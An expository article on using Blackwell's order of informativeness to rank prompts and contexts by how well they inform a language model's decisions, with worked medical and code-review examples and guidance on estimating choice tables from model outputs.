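# Ranking prompts and contexts by how much they inform a language model's decisions

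## Decisions, signals and the Blackwell order

The Blackwell order ranks sources of information by how useful they are for making decisions. One source ranks above another when anyone can do at least as well with it as with the other, whatever their choice, stakes and starting beliefs. The statistician David Blackwell worked out much of the theory in the early 1950s, and statisticians and economists have used it since.

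Language models also make decisions based on what they read. When a model has to approve or reject a software change, someone must choose what goes into its prompt, or context, such as the full test log or a summary of it, and one reviewer's comments or several. Blackwell's order, which is defined without reference to language models, gives an exact meaning to the idea that one context informs the model's decision better than another. Hardly any published work applies the order directly to prompts. A method for doing so has to draw on economics, where researchers infer what people knew from what they chose, and on experiments with language models.

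### A decision and a signal

de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, use a medical example that is small enough to work by hand. A patient has either Covid or the flu. Which of the two it is is the *state*: the fact that decides which action is right, unknown at the moment of choosing. Before any examination the two illnesses are equally likely, and those probabilities are the *prior*. The doctor has two *actions*, to give a Covid drug or to withhold it. The *payoff* is a number for each action in each state. Here the drug is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient, who gets only the side effects, and withholding it is worth 0 either way. A prior, a list of actions and a payoff for each action in each state together make a *decision problem*.

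Without more information, treating everybody earns ½ × 30 − ½ × 20 = 5 on average, which is more than 0. The doctor can also check for a cough before deciding.

| | Cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|
| Covid | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Flu | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A table like this, with the probability of each signal in each state, is an *experiment* in Blackwell's sense, even if nobody intervenes on anything. Bayes' rule turns each signal into a *posterior*, the probability of the state after seeing the signal. A cough raises the probability of Covid from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70, about 0.64, and its absence lowers the probability to 0.05/0.30, about 0.17. Since 70% of patients cough, the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.5, the same as the prior. The posteriors average to the prior in every experiment, because if beliefs rose on average, the prior would have been too low to begin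 with.

Treating pays when the probability of Covid is above 0.4, the point where 30p equals 20(1 − p). Call that the action threshold. The two posteriors fall on either side of it, so the doctor treats the patients who cough and no one else, and earns ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5. The *value of information* is the gain over the best she could do without the signal, here 8.5 − 5 = 3.5. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes it in general as

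$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)],$$

where $u$ is the payoff, $a$ the action, $\theta$ the state and $s$ the signal. It is never negative, because the doctor can always ignore the cough. It can be zero even for a signal that moves her beliefs a good deal. One of Liang's exercises has a test that is right three times in four, two equally likely states, and a payoff of 1 for an action that matches the state. Running the test again, independently, adds nothing. If the runs agree she does what she would have done after one, and if they disagree she is back at even odds, so she is right 75% of the time in either case. Somebody with an action threshold of 0.8 would feel differently. One run never takes them past 0.75, while two agreeing runs take them to 0.9.

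### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

Suppose a nurse notes whether the patient coughs but misses one cough in ten, at random and regardless of the illness. The doctor sees only the note, which records a cough for 81% of Covid patients and 45% of flu patients. The doctor's expected payoff drops from 8.5 to 7.65. The note is a *garbling* of the cough: a signal made from another signal by adding noise or discarding detail, without using any further information about the state (here, the illness). If the nurse missed coughs only in flu patients, her mistakes would depend on the illness, and the note would be more informative than the cough itself.

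In symbols, experiment $Q$ is a garbling of experiment $P$ if there is a table $M$, the same in every state, with

$$Q(z\mid\theta)=\sum_s M(z\mid s)\,P(s\mid\theta).$$

The nurse's slip is the basic kind of garbling, which replaces one signal with another at a fixed rate regardless of the state. Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, show that a continuous path of such replacements connects any experiment to any of its garblings, up to relabelling or splitting signals in ways that don't change the information they carry.

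Blackwell's theorem, for finitely many states and signals, says that the following three conditions are equivalent:

1. $Q$ is a garbling of $P$.
2. In every decision problem, a Bayesian who maximises expected payoff does at least as well with $P$ as with $Q$.
3. Starting from a prior that rules out no state, the posteriors under $P$ are a *mean-preserving spread* of the posteriors under $Q$. That is, you can produce $P$'s posteriors by taking each of $Q$'s and scattering it around its own value, leaving the average where it was.

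When these conditions hold, $P$ ranks at least as high as $Q$ in the Blackwell order. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that the garbling condition implies the payoff condition, but could prove the converse only for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

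The payoff condition covers every possible set of actions and payoffs, including ones nobody will ever face, but one can check it by looking for a single noise table $M$. If $P$ does at least as well as the other signal for every set of actions and payoffs under one prior that gives each state a positive probability, it does so under any prior.

### Why noise never helps, and why the converse holds

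Someone who has a signal from $P$ can use $M$ to add noise to it, which produces a simulated $Q$-signal. They can then follow any plan they would have followed with a real $Q$-signal. The simulated signal has the same distribution as the real one in every state, so the plan has the same expected utility in every state. The best plan using $P$ is therefore at least as good as the best plan using $Q$.

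The same fact can be shown geometrically. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The best available payoff is the upper edge of all those lines, which bends upwards; for the doctor it is the larger of 0 and 50p − 20. Börgers (2023) explains the bend in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*. The best action for an average of two beliefs is still available at each belief separately, where another action may do better. Spreading beliefs around a fixed average can therefore raise the expected payoff but never lower it.

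Garbling a signal makes posterior beliefs less spread out. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a numerical example with worked code. Starting from even odds, a three-signal experiment leads to posteriors of 6/7, 1/2 and 1/7. If a coin flip assigns each occurrence of the middle signal to one of its neighbours, two signals remain, with posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4. Further processing cannot recover the posterior of 6/7, because any garbling of the two-signal version has posteriors that are weighted averages of 3/4 and 1/4.

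These arguments and the theorem assume that the reader updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and that reading the signal doesn't reduce the payoff. They also assume that the person who reads the signal and the person who receives the payoff have the same interests. QuantEcon describes cases where a decision maker prefers a less informative signal because an agent with other aims observes it and she has to induce that agent to report it. It isn't obvious that a language model satisfies any of these assumptions, and its updating may fail in ways that make extra text harmful.

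The converse says that if $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$, then someone with some set of payoffs does strictly better with $Q$ than with $P$. Liang's proof, in outline, takes the available actions to be the names of $Q$'s signals. A person who sees $Q$ can announce the signal they saw, and the resulting table of actions by state is $Q$ itself. No rule based on $P$ can produce that table, because such a rule would be a garbling that turns $P$ into $Q$. The tables that rules based on $P$ *can* produce form a closed convex set (flipping a coin between two rules gives the mixture of their tables), so some flat surface separates that set from $Q$'s table. The coefficients of that surface give one number for each action in each state, which makes them a payoff table. Someone with those payoffs, who starts out thinking all the states equally likely, earns strictly more from $Q$ than from $P$. Börgers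 proves the same result through a zero-sum game in which one player picks the losses and the other picks the noise.

The separating argument is useful because it is constructive. When no garbling exists, it yields a specific task on which the supposedly better source performs worse.

### Sources the order cannot rank

The Blackwell order is partial, and many pairs of experiments have no ranking. De Oliveira and colleagues give their doctor another symptom, fever, which half of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have. For the Covid drug, fever is a poorer guide than the cough, with a payoff of 6.5 against 8.5. For a drug that works on the flu, fever is the better guide. Each symptom is better for some decision problem, so neither is a garbling of the other and the two are *incomparable*. The researchers remark that unranked sources will be common because the order's requirements are so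 strict.

A simpler pair of sources shows where such a reversal comes from. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and let p be the posterior probability of the first. The steady source always gives an answer and is right 80% of the time, so p is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. The all-or-nothing source reveals the state with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives no information, so p is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Let acting be worth p − t, where t is the action threshold, and not acting be worth 0.

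| Action threshold | No signal | Steady source | All-or-nothing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

At a threshold of 0.5, every answer from the steady source is good enough to act on, whereas the all-or-nothing source gives no answer more than half the time. At 0.15, the default is to act, and only strong evidence against acting can change the decision. The steady source never lowers the belief below 0.2, so its value is zero. The all-or-nothing source lowers the belief to 0 in a fifth of cases, avoiding a loss of 0.15 each time. Overall, the steady source is more valuable at thresholds between 1/3 and 2/3 and less valuable outside that range.

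With two states, it is enough to compare $P$ and $Q$ at every threshold. QuantEcon explains that any convex function of the belief is a mixture of functions of the form max(p − t, 0), plus a straight line that doesn't affect the comparison. So $P$ ranks above $Q$ if it does at least as well at every threshold. This shortcut does not work for three or more states, where one has to search for the noise table itself.

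If each source is summarised by a single number, the ranking depends on which number is used. The steady source gives a higher probability of guessing the state correctly, 0.8 against 0.7. But it has lower *mutual information*, which measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the state on average, at 0.19 against 0.28 (in natural-log units). The variance of its posteriors is also slightly lower, 0.09 against 0.10. None of these measures falls when a source improves in Blackwell's sense, which Cheng and Kim take to be the basic requirement on any measure of information. However, a higher score on one of them does not establish that a source ranks higher in the Blackwell order.

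The Lehmann order, which Cheng and Kim study alongside Blackwell's, requires one source to be better only in *monotone* problems, where states and actions each have a natural order and higher actions do better in higher states. It therefore ranks more pairs than Blackwell's order. With two states, however, the two orders agree, so the Lehmann order doesn't rank the steady and the all-or-nothing source either.

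### What the text contains, what the model extracts, what its choices show

So far, "information" has meant a table of signals by state. When a language model is involved, the word has three meanings, which do not always coincide.

The text contains information about the state. A *context source* is the procedure that produces the text. For example, it might run the tests and paste in the log, so that a sound program and a broken one tend to produce different texts. A context source is an experiment whose signals are texts, so the theorem ranks two context sources without involving a model. Deleting part of a context is a garbling, so a context that includes everything in another ranks at least as high. Writing a summary from the log alone is also a garbling, so the log ranks at least as high as the summary. Blackwell proved that adding the same further source to both contexts preserves their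 ranking, provided that source is independent of each of them given the state. Without independence, this can fail. An encryption key alone gives no information about the state, so it ranks below a decent hint, but when the encrypted message is added to both, the key is more useful than the hint.

A model can extract at most the information contained in its text, and it may extract far less. QuantEcon describes a neural network as a chain in which each layer's representation is a garbling of the one before, so information about the answer can be lost along the way but not added. What the model learned in training helps it read the text, but that knowledge is the same whichever state holds, so it doesn't help identify which one does. If the model can run a search or open another file, that is a further source of information and should be included in the experiment.

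Liang observes that a rule for turning signals into actions is itself a garbling, with the actions as its signals. A table of a model's choices by state can therefore be read as an experiment that ranks no higher than the information the model extracted. This makes the choices a lower bound on that information, sometimes far below it. In Liang's exercise with the repeated test, a person who saw two results can choose exactly like a person who saw one, so the two cannot be told apart by their choices on that task.

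A ranking of two texts need not hold further down this chain. Suppose a test log shows conclusively whether a program works, but is so long that the model reaches the right verdict from it only six times in ten. A one-line summary, written from the log, is right eight times in ten, and the model always follows it. The log ranks above the summary as a text, but below it when the two are ranked by the model's choices. Someone deciding what to put in a prompt needs to know what the model extracts and chooses, and the theorem can't be used to rank texts on either until someone has measured what the model does.

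## Setting up a comparison of contexts or prompts

In a hypothetical example, a language model reviews proposed changes to a program, half of which are faulty, and either blocks or merges each one. Its context can come from three sources. Source A supplies only the change, source B adds a log of test results, and source C includes everything in B plus a long discussion among developers.

### What has a rank

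The Blackwell order ranks procedures for producing test logs, not individual logs, because only a procedure has a probability for each text in each state (here, whether the change is faulty or sound). A line reporting three failed tests informs the reviewer only because faulty changes produce such lines more often than sound ones do.

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats prompts as draws from a distribution that depends on something the model can't observe. In one of its examples, a patient's pain varies continuously, but the patient reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. Training can't enable a model to distinguish two severities that get the same number. The ranking applies to whole scales rather than to single reports, such as a 7. A twenty-point scale that split each step in two would rank at least as high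 as the ten-point scale, since anyone who has the finer number can work out the coarser one.

An instruction is the same for faulty and sound changes, so its words carry no information about which kind the reviewer is reading. Considered as sources of information, all instructions tie at the bottom of the order. They can still affect how much of the other text the model uses. Write $t$ for the text, $a$ for the action and $i$ for the instruction. The choice table, meaning the probability of each action in each state, is then

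$$P_i(a\mid\theta)=\sum_t P_i(a\mid t)\,P(t\mid\theta).$$

Changing the context source changes $P(t\mid\theta)$, the distribution of texts in each state, while changing the instruction changes only $P_i(a\mid t)$, the distribution of the model's actions given a text. We can therefore rank two instructions by running both on the same texts and ranking the resulting choice tables as experiments, with each action as a signal.

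For a ranking, whether a sentence is instruction or context depends on whether its words vary with the state, not on where it sits in the prompt. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) divides a prompt into a system prompt, a context and a user prompt, and treats the user prompt as the observation. Suppose a team adds "check this one twice" only to changes by new contributors, who make more mistakes. That sentence is a signal and belongs to the context source, even if it sits in the system prompt. Worked examples that stay the same for every item belong to the instruction.

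*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) comes close to comparing instructions. Eight models looked for security flaws in code that stayed fixed while the surrounding text varied. The shares of flawed code and safe code that the models flagged moved together, while precision, the share of flags that were correct, stayed flat. The conference committee that assessed the work concluded that the text changed how willing the models were to flag code, not how well they could tell flawed code from safe code. Blackwell's ordering leads to a slightly different conclusion. If precision were exactly constant, one could reproduce the more reluctant model's table by randomly discarding a fixed share of the more willing model's flags. The reluctant model's table would therefore be a garbling of the willing model's table and would rank below it.

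*An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) describes an older way to rank instructions that doesn't require knowing the state. It scores prompt templates, the fixed wording into which each item's data go, by the mutual information between the filled-in prompt and the model's output. The score was a useful stand-in for accuracy across a range of language tasks. But it measures how far the output depends on the text, and the text varies in many ways unrelated to the state. A reviewer that blocked every Python change and merged every Java change could get the highest possible score without detecting any faults. Excluding such cases requires knowing which changes are faulty.

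### Choosing the state, the prior and the payoffs

"Faulty" needs a definition that someone can check without relying on a model's judgment. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, require a finite list of mutually exclusive states, with the true one identifiable for every item. For the reviewer, a change is faulty if it fails a set of tests whose results appear in none of the contexts. The log in source B comes from the project's ordinary tests, which miss some faults and sometimes fail for unrelated reasons. "Badly written" would not work as a state because people would disagree about which changes fit it.

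The state should also change which action is best. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which an optimisation program calculates the value of each hidden fact. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best attainable profit but doesn't change the best blend, so a planner who knows all the other facts loses nothing by not knowing that price.

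The sample sets the prior, so if half the sampled changes are faulty, the prior is one half, whatever the rate in the original repositories. Sampling can also bias the comparison. If the faulty changes came from one project and the sound ones from another, the model could tell them apart by coding style, and source A would look far more informative than it would be in use. The faulty and sound changes should therefore come from the same projects and periods, and the model should review every change with each context source being compared. Each review also needs a fresh conversation, or the model could use its earlier verdicts to guess how many faulty changes remain.

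The prompt must also give the model the prior and the payoffs. Hullman and her co-authors examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only 10 had given participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best decision. People who don't know how they will be scored have to guess at a goal, and researchers then can't tell a poor choice from a good choice made for a different goal. The same reasoning applies to a model whose prompt leaves out the payoff for merging a faulty change. So the prompt should state that half the changes are faulty, list "block" and "merge" as the only answers, and give the payoff of each in each state. The experimenter must then use the same payoffs to score the results. Hullman and her co-authors also judge a decision by the information available when it was made, so a reviewer who merges a change after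 seeing a reassuring log may have chosen well even if the change turns out to be faulty.

With equal penalties for the two kinds of error, blocking is right whenever the probability of a fault is above 1/2. If the penalty for merging a faulty change is four times the penalty for blocking a sound one, the threshold falls to 1/5. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varies the stakes by making a correct answer worth 1 in a game of guessing animals and 10 in medical diagnosis. The larger payoff matters in those tasks because the model weighs it against a penalty for each question it asks the user. For a reviewer who can't ask anything, only the ratio of the two error penalties matters, so multiplying all the payoffs by ten would leave the best action unchanged.

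### Keeping the rest constant, including what the model knows

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a "comparison contract". Most of the team work for a company that sells memory systems for such agents. The contract specifies, among other things, what information is available and when, what the reader can look up again, which tools it has and which decisions it can make, how errors count, and which resources to count, at which stage and in which units. For the reviewer, this means using the same model version, instruction, sampling settings and allowance for reasoning under A, B and C. Tools need particular care because a reviewer that can run the tests itself under source A may obtain most of what source B supplies, and the comparison would then be between two ways of delivering a log.

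A model may remember from training that a project's developers withdrew the change under review a week later. Unlike general knowledge, such as how Python works, this memory depends on the state, which is whether the change is faulty or sound. It therefore acts as a private signal that the model has under every context source. A reviewer with such memories could do well under A and gain little from the log, which could make test logs seem uninformative.

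*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a signal's value as how much an idealised agent gains by adding it to some baseline information. The model's memory belongs in that baseline. Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of two facts. Tang and colleagues measure a fact's worth, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the loss still possible under the safest plan made without it. In one ride-sharing task, a vehicle's early return time scores 0.353 for a planner who knows only the written records, but 0.007 for one who knows all the other hidden facts. The score for a limit on ride times rises from 0 to 0.141.

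An experimenter can reduce the problem by using changes written after the model's training ended, or by planting and removing faults by hand so that remembering the original no longer determines the answer. Running the reviewer with only the project's name and the change's number also helps. If the reviewer still blocks faulty changes more often than sound ones, it has information that didn't come from the context.

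### Pairs with a known order

Before trusting a ranking of A, B and C, it helps to have pairs of sources for which we know for certain which text is more informative. One can build these pairs by appending material to a text, deleting material from it, or adding noise that doesn't depend on the state.

Take appending first. One source produces a text $t$, and a longer source produces the same $t$ followed by an addition $x$. Let $M$ be the rule that keeps $t$ and drops $x$, so that $M(z\mid t,x)$ is 1 if $z=t$ and 0 otherwise. Applying it to the longer source gives

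$$\sum_{t,x}M(z\mid t,x)\,P(t,x\mid\theta)=\sum_x P(z,x\mid\theta)=P(z\mid\theta),$$

which is the shorter source. The rule is the same in every state, so the shorter source is a garbling of the longer one, and the longer one ranks at least as high. In plain words, a reader can always ignore the addition, as the doctor could ignore the cough. In practice, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cautions, people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight.

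The proof places no conditions on $x$, which may be redundant, mistaken or a deliberate lie. But $t$ must remain intact, and the reader must be able to see where it ends. If the software cuts the start of the log to make room for the discussion, C no longer contains B, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The same argument applies in reverse to deletion, provided the deletion rule depends only on the text. Such a rule could remove every line with the word "error", or ten lines at random. Removing the line that exposes the fault doesn't meet this condition, because sound changes have no such line and whoever applies the rule must therefore know the state. The gap itself could also reveal the fault.

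Adding noise also works under the same condition. One could replace the log with a note that it is unavailable for a randomly chosen fifth of the changes, or reverse each reported test result with probability 0.1. A summary written from the log alone also works, but a summarising model that already has information about the project might add details the log doesn't contain.

Pairs built like this keep their order even when the reviewer has its own memories, as long as the added noise doesn't depend on them. The reviewer has the same memories with either text, and given the more informative one, it can still drop the addition or apply the noise itself. The order isn't guaranteed for two separate sources whose tables happen to be related by a garbling, because a private memory might make the less informative source more useful, as a key makes an encrypted message readable.

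Even when one text is known to contain more information than another, a model may not make better decisions with it. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which the right plan depends on two yes-or-no facts. The best plan has an average loss of 3/8 with neither fact and 1/4 with one of them. A reader that uses a default plan unless it has both facts still loses 3/8 on average when given one, so it misses the 1/8 reduction that an ideal reader would get. A reader that uses text in a fixed way can also do worse with the richer text. If a model does worse with the richer text in a pair built to have a known order, and the difference is too large to be chance, the cause is how the model uses the text.

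### The length-matched control

Source C contains a discussion that source B lacks, and it is longer. Length and the placement of evidence can affect a model's answers by themselves, so the comparison needs another source in which B is followed by neutral text that matches the discussion in length and position.

Adding neutral text to B doesn't change the information it provides, so B and its padded version rank equally. The padded version can't rank lower because it still contains all of B, and B can't rank lower because anyone who has it could generate the filler themselves. If the reviewer's choices get worse with the padding, the cause is length or position. If they get worse with the discussion but not with the padding, something in the discussion is responsible.

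Choosing the filler takes some care. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put three kinds of padding between the evidence and the question: essays, blank space, and tokens hidden from the model's attention but still counted in its positions. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether such padding is in fact neutral. The comparison held length and the position of the evidence fixed, and used random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence as visible filler. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave these results:

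| Padding, at 4,096 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same text, hidden from attention | 53.9% |
| Visible blank space | 36.0% |

Blank space reduced accuracy more than any other filler, even though it seems the most neutral. Hidden tokens leave long gaps between positions, which don't occur in training, so their effect is not due to length alone. Visible neutral text is therefore the better control, although it still reduced accuracy for one of the five models in Liu's main experiment, which tested finding a number in a long text. All five models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, so anyone using this control on a larger model should test the filler again.

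A control modeled on the planning tasks of Tang's group would resemble a developer discussion more closely than random numbers do. Those tasks pair each fact that matters with a similarly worded fact about another object, which doesn't change the best plan. For the reviewer, the equivalent would be a randomly chosen discussion of comparable length about another change. It carries no information about the change under review, so as a text it also ties with B, but talk of another program's faults may distract the model. Running both controls separates the effect of length from the effect of plausible but irrelevant talk.

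Deletions can also be matched for length. *SELD* (2026), a study of evidence lost when software compresses a context, compares a compressed text missing a sentence that supports the answer with a version missing a sentence that doesn't. The two prompts are the same length, and the researchers fixed the definitions before any model read the prompts. If a model does worse without the supporting sentence, prompt length can't be the reason.

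### The code reviewer in numbers

The invented reviewer scores 1 for blocking a faulty change or merging a sound one, and 0 otherwise. Its choice tables are below.

| Context source | Faulty: block | Faulty: merge | Sound: block | Sound: merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: change alone | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B: change and test log | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C: change, log and discussion | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

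These probabilities are exact, but for a real model one would have to estimate them by sampling its outputs or reading its log-probabilities. With half the changes faulty, the expected payoff is 0.70 under A, 0.85 under B and 0.775 under C. C ranks above B, and B above A, because C contains everything in B and B contains everything in A. Yet the reviewer's expected payoff is lower with the discussion than without it.

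In a batch of 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, adding the discussion raises the expected number of faulty changes merged from 10 to 40 and lowers the expected number of sound changes blocked from 20 to 5. A team that minds false alarms far more than missed faults might prefer to include the discussion.

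## Estimating how a model's choices depend on the state

When an experimenter estimates a choice table from a real model's outputs, chance affects each entry through both the changes sampled and the answers the model gave for them.

### From outputs to a table

Take source B, which supplies the change and a test log. The experimenter collects $n$ faulty changes and $n$ sound ones and runs the source on each. Call a change, together with the text the source produced for it, an *item*. The model reads every item $m$ times, each time in a new conversation, and a short program sorts each output into one of the listed actions. Let $Y_{kj}$ be 1 if run $j$ on item $k$ ended in action $a$, and 0 otherwise. The estimated probability of that action in state $\theta$ is

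$$\hat P(a\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}Y_{kj},$$

where $k$ runs over the items in that state. The average is taken within each item first and across items afterwards. If some runs fail, this keeps the items with more surviving runs from counting for more.

With 200 faulty and 200 sound changes, each row of the table is estimated from 200 of the 400 items. If a summarising model writes part of the text, its randomness is part of the context source, so each run should use a new summary.

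The table also applies to only one wording of one instruction. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on questions from three benchmarks, using seven equivalent wordings and five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording was repeated and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Repeated runs of one prompt therefore can't show how much rephrasing the instruction would change the table. An experimenter who wants a conclusion about the context source under any reasonable instruction should spread several wordings across the items and use the same wordings in both states.

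### Why new items help more than repeats

Consider the sound changes and the action "merge". Some sound changes are easy, and the model merges them nearly every time. Others look suspicious, and it merges them half the time or less. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the model merges item $k$, and let $p$ be the average of $q_k$ over all the sound changes the source could have produced. A single run on a randomly drawn item ends in a merge with probability $p$, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. That variance splits into two parts:

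$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(q_k)+\mathbb{E}[q_k(1-q_k)].$$

The variance of $q_k$ comes from the draw of the item, and the remaining term comes from the draw of the answer once the item is fixed. Averaging $m$ independent runs on the same item divides the answer term by $m$ and leaves the item term alone. Now let $r$ be the item term's share of the total, $\mathrm{Var}(q_k)/[p(1-p)]$. It is also the correlation between two answers to the same item. Averaging over $n$ independently drawn items then gives

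$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[r+\frac{1-r}{m}\right].$$

If $r$ is 1, the model always gives the same answer to the same item, so repeats add no information. If $r$ is 0, all items are alike and a repeat is as informative as a new item. For the reviewer under source B, $p$ is 0.8 for merging sound changes. Suppose $r$ is 0.6.

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one sample each | 200 | 0.028 |
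| 200 items, ten samples each | 2,000 | 0.023 |
| 200 items, unlimited samples | – | 0.022 |
| 400 items, one sample each | 400 | 0.020 |

Doubling the number of items from 200 to 400 is better than repeating the original 200 any number of times, and it takes a fifth as many runs as running each of the 200 ten times.

The value 0.6 is invented, but it is at the low end of the range that Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured on real models in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. The correlation within a problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeating could help on only a few. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%.

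Those figures come from one benchmark at a low sampling temperature of 0.3 (the temperature sets how evenly a model spreads its draws over the possible next words), and they shouldn't be applied to other tasks. Two tasks can have the same average score and very different values of $r$. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the American standards agency, describes two tasks on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. One task is solving word problems about a small table, and the other is judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, and their scores also varied more between table questions, so $r$ would be higher for the table task.

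Estimating $r$ requires at least two runs per item, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three. They also give a rule for what to do when items are expensive, as they are for the reviewer if somebody has to plant each fault by hand and check it. In the notation used here, if preparing an item costs $c$ times as much as a run, the best number of runs per item is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}\,c}.$$

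When $r$ is 0.6 and adding an item takes as many resources as 24 runs, four runs per item is best. If adding an item takes no resources, one run per item is best.

It is tempting to take the number of runs from someone else's protocol. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposed one for studies that repeatedly ask models to recommend brands. The first version set fixed tiers of runs. He later found that the reliability figures behind them had come from a generator of synthetic data in the analysis notebook, and withdrew the tiers. In the corrected analysis, one or two runs were enough to compare 250 different questions reliably, while data on five versions of a single question were too noisy to settle any number. His advice now is to run a pilot. (All the data come from his own research group, and a company he is affiliated with sells a product that implements the protocol.)

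### Which changes the table is about

The formula treats the 200 sound changes as a sample from a larger population. If the experimenter cared only about those 200, the item term would vanish and ten samples each would give a standard error of 0.006. NIST calls accuracy on the fixed questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the population generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. Blackwell's order ranks procedures for producing texts, so a choice table should estimate choices over the population and use the larger standard error. This requires a population that someone can describe. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems on a website, and they concede that treating these as a random draw is an idealisation.

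Repeats help more when comparing two contexts on the same changes. A hard change tends to be hard under both contexts, so subtracting one context's result from the other's cancels much of the item term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models on the same questions, across more than a hundred thousand pairs. The answers usually contributed more randomness than the questions, but the balance depended on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the questions contributed more at temperature 0.2 and the answers more at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

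Wang compares pairs of models, but the same arithmetic applies to one model with two contexts. Suppose both contexts have $p$ at 0.8 and $r$ at 0.6, and the merge probabilities of individual changes correlate at 0.9 between them. With 200 items and one sample per item in each context, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.027. Taking ten samples per item reduces it to 0.013, while doubling the items reduces it only to 0.019. New items still reduce the error more per run, since 2,000 items sampled once would bring it below 0.009. But an experimenter with only 200 usable changes has good reason to sample each one repeatedly.

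### Sampling the answers, reading token probabilities, or asking

Sampling measures how often the model takes each action under the settings in use, including the effect of any reasoning it writes before the verdict. It works with any model that produces output. Its main drawback is the number of runs it needs, and it misleads mostly when the experiment's settings differ from those in use.

Many models can also report *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the verdict is a single token, one run gives the probability of every verdict. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, worked out when this agrees with sampling. They find the token at which an output first commits to one of the alternatives, take the probabilities of the alternatives there, and rescale them to sum to 1. The average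 over runs equals the model's choice frequencies if the model samples at temperature 1 from its full vocabulary. This is because the rescaled probability of "merge", given the text before the deciding token, is the chance that the run ends in a merge, and averaging over all the ways a run can begin gives the overall chance.

Estimates from log-probabilities also vary less than counts of sampled choices, unless the model is already certain at the deciding token. Sun and Zhang had a model play consumers facing different prices, and log-probabilities gave about as accurate an estimate of price sensitivity as sampling, with a twentieth of the computation. The saving is smaller for a choice table because log-probabilities remove only the noise from sampling answers. That is the only noise in Sun and Zhang's comparison, which holds the prompt fixed, but a choice table also has noise from which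 items were drawn. For a reviewer that answers immediately, reading the log-probabilities once for each of 200 items gives a standard error of 0.022, the same as unlimited sampling on those items, compared with 0.028 for one sampled answer per item.

Temperature changes the probabilities in the table as well as the noise in their estimates. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the sampling probabilities at temperature $T$. If a model assigns 0.8 to "merge" and 0.2 to "block", the odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{1/T}$ to 1.

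| Temperature | Probability of "merge" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

Truncation has a similar effect. With *nucleus sampling*, the software keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold and drops the rest. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that assigns 0.92 to "merge" and 0.08 to "block" never blocks. If the model gives its verdict immediately, the experimenter can apply the same rescaling and truncation to the log-probabilities. No such correction exists if the model reasons first, because the temperature also changes the reasoning. Some models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini in the runs by Zhou and colleagues, accept neither a temperature nor a truncation setting.

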